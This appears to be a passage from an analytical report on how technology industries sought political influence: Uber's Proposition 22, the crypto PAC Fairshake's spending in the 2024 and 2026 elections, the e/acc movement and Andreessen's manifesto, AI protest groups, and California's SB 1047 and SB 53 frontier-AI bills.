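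Proposition 22 outlasted the New York deal. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023 and California's supreme court upheld it in 2024. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize while remaining contractors, as part of a bargain that also reduced the insurance the companies had to carry. One reason Proposition 22 lasted longer is that New York's council could revisit the subject whenever it had a majority, while most amendments to Proposition 22 required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature, which could keep the rules in place even after public sympathy for the companies had faded.

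### Fairshake's method

Cryptocurrency companies had less to offer the ordinary voter than Uber did. Tens of millions of Americans own digital tokens, but few rely on them in daily life, so voters had less reason to care which agency supervised an exchange. The industry has sought political influence mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC whose chief backers include the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

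Fairshake and its affiliates have a very large fund. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that the crypto industry as a whole spent roughly half a billion dollars over the 2024 and 2026 elections. In 2026 its PACs spent more than $170 million of the about $260 million they had, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The remaining money can still worry legislators who face the next election.

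Fairshake spends much of its money against a few candidates, and its advertisements seldom mention cryptocurrency. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic candidate in California's Senate primary, on advertisements about her campaign donors, and she lost. The advertisements seemed like ordinary political attacks to voters, but other politicians could see that Fairshake had paid for them.

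The PAC also spends smaller amounts on many candidates who are almost certain to win. The writer Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It rewards friendly legislators and raises the PAC's success rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to Coinbase, chose its endorsements similarly in 2024. Of 39 candidates it endorsed, 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

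### Ohio in 2024 and the laws that followed

Fairshake's most important target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democratic critic of cryptocurrency who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The industry spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won by about 3.6 percentage points. Fairshake said Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

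The claim is possible but unproven. Brown lost by 3.6 points, so advertising could have changed the result by moving a little over 1.8 percent of voters from one candidate to the other. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so Brown ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate and might have lost even if the cryptocurrency industry had spent nothing.

Congress became friendlier to the industry. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. A photograph with an article by Moore (2026) shows the heads of Coinbase, Gemini and Tether at the signing. The Senate had passed the bill 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. Republican leader John Thune later praised its "light-touch approach", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic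 concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Although the act added federal rules, the industry benefited because it could accept them and they made stablecoins more respectable.

Enforcement changed more abruptly. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, policed cryptocurrency aggressively. Under Trump, a former adviser to the industry chairs the agency, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). This relief came from a change of president, so a future president could reverse it.

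The industry therefore wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, to make its gains harder to undo. The 600-plus-page bill would have given most oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a much smaller agency than the SEC. Critics saw this as a way to escape scrutiny, which executives denied. The House passed a version in 2025, but in September 2026 a Senate motion that needed 60 votes failed, 49 to 50. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it.

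### The 2026 elections

In November 2026 Brown ran for the Senate again, this time against the Republican incumbent Jon Husted. Cryptocurrency PACs spent about $64 million on the race, more than they had ever spent on one contest, and Brown won decisively. He had lost in 2024, when they spent less. The obvious difference is that the national mood had shifted from Republicans, who won the presidency and the Senate in 2024, to Democrats, who took Congress in 2026. Two races with different opponents cannot isolate the effect of the money, but they suggest that it was smaller than the effect of the swing between the parties.

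After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) grouped the races by how close they were.

| Fairshake's 2026 races, as White counts them | Races | Won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
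| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White's total differs slightly from the spokesman's, but the easy races explain the high success rate in both. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. Its success rate in close races was 56 percent, so the headline figure is almost no guide to the network's power to decide elections. The lower rate doesn't prove that the money was useless, since a PAC may deliberately help candidates who are behind.

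Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. It won only in Nebraska, where it spent nearly $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who lost to the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. The industry did better in primaries. Its PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, or 64 percent, went to backing winners.

Some candidates used the industry's spending against it. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, the industry's involvement became "a lightning rod" even with its "coy strategy", according to Fortune (2026). Juliana Stratton won the Democratic nomination for the Senate despite more than $10 million in spending against her, and La Shawn Ford won the nomination in a House race despite $2.5 million. Lang and Price also report that some progressive candidates successfully attacked their rivals over ties to cryptocurrency.

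This is the closest thing to a backlash in the cryptocurrency case, and people were reacting more to the money than to the technology. White had been unsure whether the Illinois results reflected anger at the spending or strong opponents, and thinks November brought "a clearer answer". But the November results are hard to interpret because Democrats were winning all over the country, including in races where the industry spent little or nothing.

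### Persuasion, fear or inattention

The cryptocurrency industry's victories provide little evidence that promoting a technology wins over the public, because persuasion explains them poorly. Fairshake's advertisements did not argue for lighter rules on digital tokens, which suggests that its strategists doubted voters wanted them. They may have had good reason to avoid the subject, since the exchange FTX had collapsed in 2022 and its founder had gone to prison for fraud. Uber did make a public case for its service, and Proposition 22 is the best evidence here that such a case can win a majority, though it took an enormous budget.

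Fear among legislators fits the events of 2025 better. Democrats had just seen Brown lose when 18 of their senators voted for the stablecoin bill. Some may have thought a few rules were better than none, and the votes alone don't show how many were afraid. But no Democrat voted to advance the Clarity Act in September 2026, even though an election was seven weeks away and a large fund was ready for use against them.

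By then the bill had become tied to Trump's cryptocurrency interests. White writes in *Issue 107* that Democrats wanted ethics rules and Republicans offered a provision that would expire when Trump left office. Fear of Fairshake may have been enough to win votes on an obscure bill that Democrats had no strong reason to oppose, but it could not outweigh a scandal that mattered to their supporters.

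Voters' inattention probably helped the cryptocurrency industry as well. White claims in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that most voters do not know about the spending, but cites no poll to show it. The better results in primaries also suggest that inattention helped, because fewer people vote in them and party labels offer no guidance. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this pattern, although Fairshake's advertisements were everywhere and only their purpose was inconspicuous. Uber won in New York and California under intense publicity, so inattention cannot account for its victories.

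The cryptocurrency industry now faces a Democratic Congress that may investigate its ties to Trump. But the election did not repeal the stablecoin law or change who runs the SEC.

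## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps finance Fairshake, also published the best-known piece of techno-optimist advocacy about AI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen posted the combative *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website on October 16, 2023. He took some of its language from effective accelerationism, which had started on Twitter seventeen months earlier as a reaction against people who wanted to slow AI down. The opposition therefore predates the manifesto, although protests against AI companies grew in the years after it was published.

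### How e/acc began

AI safety was a small research field for many years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began working on it in 2005, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of e/acc in The New Atlantis. Many of the field's supporters were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Technology executives gave them some support but rarely engaged with their arguments.

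In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", a name that mocked effective altruism. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had gone to work on machine learning at a large technology company. In early March 2023 Verdon and a co-founder known as Bayeslord described the movement's origins in an online audio discussion with Andreessen. Verdon said the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety", according to a loose transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

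Bayeslord gave a more specific reason, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how civilization might survive if technology made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord read it as a recommendation for world government and universal surveillance. That outcome began to seem plausible to him as people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who financed effective altruist causes, gained political power.

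This account fits Meyer and Staggenborg's theory of countermovements well, with the usual roles reversed. The safety advocates seemed to be succeeding, their success threatened work that the founders valued, and the founders soon gained a powerful ally in Andreessen. The founders also had motives unrelated to safety. Verdon disliked the bureaucracy of big technology companies and wanted to cheer up talented engineers who were depressed about the future. Still, even friends of the movement describe it as a response. The investor Joe Lonsdale calls it a "cultural counterforce" to the "degrowth and doomer movements".

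The two famous open letters came after e/acc's launch. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of the "risk of extinction from AI".

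One participant, the musician Grimes, thought e/acc was already producing a backlash. In March 2023 she told its founders that they were "freaking people out" and causing people at nonprofits to panic and "agitate for government regulation", The New Atlantis reports. This is the most direct claim of backlash in e/acc's early history, and Grimes knew people on both sides. But she did not name the nonprofits, and they had a more obvious reason to panic, since ChatGPT had become hugely popular that winter and OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter.

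### Physics and free markets

The founders set out their doctrine in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb more energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe favors futures in which matter has captured more usable energy and turned it into entropy, or disorder. They believe this tendency produced life, evolution and intelligence. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it sends resources to the organisms that use them best.

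Their argument against regulation uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they put it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose an industry has two equally large groups of firms. One group grows by 10 percent a year and the other not at all, so the industry grows by 5 percent in the first year. The growing firms then make up 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, of the industry, so it grows by 5.24 percent in the second year. If a regulator had made every firm grow by 5 percent, the industry's growth would have stayed at 5 percent. The founders therefore want many firms to try different things, even if some fail, and they doubt that officials can predict a chaotic system well enough to choose for everyone.

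The example also shows a weakness in the argument, which is that the theorem can't establish whether the outcome is good. "Fitness" here means only growth, so competition will favor the faster-growing firms even if they grow by selling something dangerous.

The appeal to physics has the same problem. The founders want to follow the "will of the universe" and have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, since they expect intelligence to need other kinds of bodies to reach the stars. A reader commented on the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body would nourish the ecosystem. Her death may well be natural, but that is no reason to withhold treatment. And if the universe made acceleration inevitable, there would be little need for a movement to promote it.

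The best arguments for e/acc don't depend on its claims about physics. People who die because a treatment arrived ten years late are hard to identify, so politicians tend to neglect them. Officials with the power to stop dangerous research could use the same power against rivals or critics. Large AI companies may also welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford. The New Atlantis reported that onlookers suspected this when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation. People also usually learn how to make a technology safe by using it. The founders didn't object to all safety work. Bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work", while hoping that the "apocalyptoids" would lose.

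Verdon used the pandemic as an example of learning by experiment. He argued that China imposed one policy on everyone, whereas American states tried different policies and found a good compromise sooner. By that reasoning, states should also be free to try different AI laws, yet AI investors later campaigned to override those laws.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In the March 2023 discussion, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s, and that it turns politics into a fight over a fixed supply of wealth. By October he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, 404 Media noted. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. The text reads like a creed, with 113 uses of "We believe" in about 5,200 words, according to a count by Jones (2023) for Fortune.

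Andreessen thinks "everything good is downstream of growth". He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also thinks more technology can solve any material problem.

He then argues that technology needs free markets. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. Prices bring it together instead, which makes the market a "discovery machine". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But an average across many innovations doesn't show that any particular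 one is beneficial, and the division of gains between innovators and customers doesn't measure harm to anyone else.

The most provocative passage applies this to AI. Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so he says any slowdown "will cost lives" and calls those deaths "a form of murder". It is reasonable to count the deaths a delay would cause, but he counts only the lives that AI might save. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would lead to a million deaths but would also slightly reduce the chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive. If the delay cut that chance by one in 8,000, it would save as many lives on average as it lost, because 8 billion divided by 8,000 is one million. Andreessen could reply that the danger is imaginary or that a delay would not reduce it. Calling delay murder does not settle either of these questions,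 which are what he and the safety advocates really disagree about.

In a section near the end of the manifesto titled "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He blames a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also attacks monopolies, central planning, universities and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action until they have reason to think it safe. He thinks people who hold the bad ideas suffer from resentment and rage.

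The manifesto's list insulted climate campaigners, content moderators and AI safety researchers, groups that had little to do with one another. If promotion provokes opposition by uniting its targets, the manifesto should have provoked unusually strong opposition. But Andreessen named no bill and made no specific demand of legislators, so opponents had no specific proposal to defeat.

### Replies and alternatives

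The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, despite some disagreements, as a remedy for the pessimism of the 2010s. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* places the movement in the older tradition of the extropians, libertarian enthusiasts for life extension, mind uploading and space travel. On that view, e/acc mostly gave a new name to beliefs that many technologists already held. Bayeslord explained its success in much the same way.

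Others thought the philosophy was a cover for business interests. Mother Jones quoted Beff Jezos calling charity "a waste" compared with investing in start-ups, and pointed out that Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of AI companies. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White rejected both effective altruism and e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. A writer for the cryptocurrency publication Unchained also grouped the two together, as branches of one ideology that ends in authoritarianism. Andreessen's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. White's objection has more force against the movement's self-image, since investors can follow the philosophy with little change to what they were already doing.

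The most developed alternative came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in an essay a month after the manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is very harmful and thought regulators had been too slow to approve vaccines. But he denied that markets choose the right technologies by themselves. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than ours.

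Buterin called his position d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He wanted to speed up inventions that help people protect themselves, rather than those that mainly help attackers. His examples included better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and he especially favored tools that people can use without relying on a central authority. He feared concentrated power as much as dangerous technology. When he asked his online followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. They were not a random sample, but they were probably fonder of technology than most people.

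According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, Buterin's essay won praise from both camps. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen preferred the essay to both e/acc and "doomerism" but found it vague about how markets would have to change.

AI safety advocates raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They argued that defensive technology might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them within another three. That would leave no time to build the defenses, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin answered the objection in *d/acc* (2025). His preferred remedy is legal liability for the people who use AI, the companies that offer it as a service and the developers who build it. He would also consider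 liability for anyone whose poorly secured equipment an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way to do this would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Nobody could approve one machine without approving all of them, which would make favoritism difficult. Buterin doubted ordinary regulation partly because governments tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster. The chip would only partly solve this problem, since a military could try to build hardware without it.

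### Influence on investors and officials

E/acc had its clearest effect on people who already worked in technology. The New Atlantis names Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom among those who noticed it. Some of them added "e/acc" to their online profiles. This took little effort, but it showed founders and investors that they could oppose AI safety advocacy in public without losing the respect of their peers.

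In 2025 several people from these circles entered the US government. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's longtime managing partner, took charge of the federal personnel office. Jim O'Neill, an investor whom The New Atlantis had listed with Tan, became deputy secretary of health and human services. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office.

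Andreessen's friends therefore gained power, and federal policy moved in the direction he wanted. It is much harder to show that the manifesto helped. Andreessen had also given money to Trump's campaign, which explains his access at least as well, and new presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders. At least one member of the group, Krishnan, had also read the other side, as he was among the people Buterin thanked for comments on a draft of the d/acc essay.

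There is no sign of a similar effect on the wider public. Beff Jezos had about 67,100 followers around December 2023, when Forbes revealed that he was Verdon, according to the newsletter Dirt. That is a tiny audience for a political movement, and some of the followers were surely critics. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their podcast episode about the manifesto on New Year's Day, with a note that the essay had "sparked widespread discussion". Journalists and technologists did discuss it widely, but that does not mean that ordinary voters noticed it.

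### The growth of protest groups

The most prominent protest group, PauseAI, also predates the manifesto. It held its first public protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI lists a protest at the first international AI summit, held in Britain that November, another at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. The group timed its November 2023 and May 2024 protests to coincide with government summits on AI, which gave it an audience and a reason to organize regardless of what investors wrote. Its growth from one city to thirteen countries in a year was therefore not necessarily a backlash against Andreessen.

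Turnout in Britain also grew too late for the manifesto to be a likely cause. In the spring of 2025, a year and a half after the manifesto was published, PauseAI's British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, in what the organizers called the largest protest ever devoted to AI's risks. About half came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI is already causing, so PauseAI's share was about 150. AI had improved greatly in the meantime, and the British organizers expect its progress to bring in most of their new members, more than their own persuasion will.

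The joint march brought together people worried about AI ethics and people worried about extinction, two groups on Andreessen's enemies list that had often disagreed with each other. But it took place 28 months after the manifesto, and the organizers credited their own coalition-building.

The Center for Genetics and Society, a California nonprofit, circulated a critique titled *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, which cited the manifesto's murder passage and its attack on "social responsibility". The critique is evidence that opponents found the manifesto useful, but not that it persuaded anyone to join a group. PauseAI's British branch has used the industry's lobbying more directly. In October 2025 it screened a documentary in Parliament about the fight over California's failed AI safety bill, partly to warn legislators what to expect from technology companies if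 Britain attempted a similar law.

The protest movement still had little money. In 2026 PauseAI's leaders said they had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries, and had only enough money to last until October. Cryptocurrency PACs had more than 400 times that amount for that year's American elections alone. PauseAI had thousands of supporters, but even sympathetic politicians did not yet feel much pressure from voters. At the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, said she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

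## California's frontier AI bills, 2024–2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, released an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, the month before Andreessen published his manifesto, and introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Andreessen's firm led the campaign against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by Wiener.

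### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 mathematical operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, would have taken on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The American Prospect noted that no known model had an estimated training cost above $100 million when the bill passed.

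The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable harm from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and publish a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was "unreasonable". From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies renting out computing power would have had to identify any customer who bought enough to train a covered model.

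If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes an amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic as the most significant. It prevented the attorney general from suing a developer for negligent safety practices, such as skipping tests, until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries, and replaced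 a planned Frontier Model Division with a smaller board. They added the $100 million minimum because the first version counted only computing operations and would have covered smaller companies as computing became cheaper.

### The campaign against it

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter arguing that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI", Fortune (2024) reported. On the firm's podcast, Midha, one of its partners, urged listeners to call their Assembly members and post on Twitter. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) thought developers would have to do the impossible and prove that nobody could misuse their models. The start-up investor Y Combinator wrote a separate letter, which more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

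Y Combinator also made the campaign's most disputed claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version then before the legislature did require developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying knowingly. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." In its answer, a16z (2024) accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued that executives would have to swear to vague estimates of risk and might face charges if they left out some remote danger. That is a reasonable worry about an overzealous prosecutor, but it is very different from jailing people for a failed prediction. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August anyway.

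The claim about start-ups was also weak. The firm pointed out that some young AI companies, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models, but these companies are start-ups only in the sense that they are new. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and the three models were not made that way.

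The opponents had a better argument about open models, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download and change. A developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener said he had never meant to require developers to do so, though Brookings found the wording ambiguous until the last amendments. Even the final bill could have discouraged some open releases. People had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous one showed a lack of reasonable care. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, predicted in a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would stop releasing open models.

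Large AI companies had other objections. Meta, which publishes open models, told Wiener that the bill might make California unfavorable to AI development, and Google also wrote to him with concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Wiener answered such warnings by saying that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by moving away.

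Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against it the next day. Some of the lobbying was less public. The American Prospect reports that a16z hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of pandemic rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

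### The supporters

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, as did California's service workers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk endorsed it two days before the Assembly vote. In September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

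In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a series of changes. On August 21, the date of OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended version was about halfway between the original and what it had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was "not certain of this".

### Rival polls

Both sides claimed public support. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, found large majorities in favor of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll by the firm Bold Decision that found more opposition than support.

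AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the Bold Decision poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), both include their questions in full. In September, AIPI wrote a third questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll (2024) | Key wording | Arguments included | Support | Oppose |
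|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Companies must "conduct safety tests", with liability for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | "small startup companies" might owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats" | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance", plus a new state board | For and against | 62% | 25% |

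Wiener called the Bold Decision question a "push poll", one written to produce a particular answer. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's language on penalties. The bill allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, but only for a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one. Just before this question, respondents had also read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

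The September poll is the most trustworthy because a critic helped write it. But the gap between 62 and 28 percent support suggests that many people had no firm opinion and were reacting to the description they were given. In AIPI's July survey, 47 percent said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Legislators therefore had little reason to fear voters, whether they supported or opposed it.

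AIPI repeated its survey in late August, with a question that opened with the same sentence as in July. Support was 70 percent, up 11 points. There is no sign that the campaign turned Californians against the bill. The increase might reflect a backlash against the campaign, but AIPI did not ask the question in a state without a campaign, and the bill had changed since July.

### The votes and the veto

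The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly approved the amended version 48 to 16 and the Senate gave its final approval 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia. More senators voted "no" the second time even though the bill had become weaker. The campaign may have persuaded some of them, but it did not come close to defeating the bill in the legislature and needed the governor to veto it.

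In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that a law for only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky.

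Newsom's second complaint resembles Midha's demand that the state regulate misuse rather than models. His first was that the bill would cover too few developers, whereas a16z had argued that it would cover too many. He didn't repeat the claim about jail. He also rejected OpenAI's view that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He mentioned the risk to innovation, and began the message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is impossible to tell from the message how much Pelosi, the lobbyists or the industry's importance to California's economy influenced him.

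### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to propose a better approach. Li had argued that SB 1047 would harm open models and young programmers. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and, after the group published its final report that June, rewrote the bill to carry out its recommendations.

Lobbying then also scaled back the new bill. In July it still required yearly outside audits from 2030. By September Wiener had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. He made these changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Anthropic supported the amended bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership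 Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, still opposed it.

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final version 29 to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. The table compares the law, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), with the earlier bill he vetoed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
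|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Catastrophe defined as | Mass casualties or, for some harms, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
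| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent it; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Penalties, damages and court orders, in suits by the attorney general | Civil penalties, in suits by the attorney general |
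| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The bills also differ on which thefts of model weights a developer must report. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft clearly raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

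SB 53 still gives the state some new powers. Large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, but the attorney general can now sue a developer that violates its framework. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which might be more capable than any model on sale. A $1 million penalty is small for these developers, though, since it is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main requirements.

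### Victory or delay

The opponents largely won on the content of the law. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits, new board and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the Assembly committee described what remained as "very light-touch". Newsom's decision to sign it also casts doubt on his first reason for vetoing SB 1047. He had faulted that bill for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. Perhaps he thought a narrow scope mattered less in a law about disclosure, but it seems more likely that he signed because the duties were lighter.

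It is less clear how much of this the public campaign achieved. Anthropic obtained the most important amendment of 2024 by proposing specific changes. Wiener made the last cuts to SB 53 about a week before the final vote, when probably few voters were watching. That fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics better than the idea that open letters and podcasts brought about the cuts.

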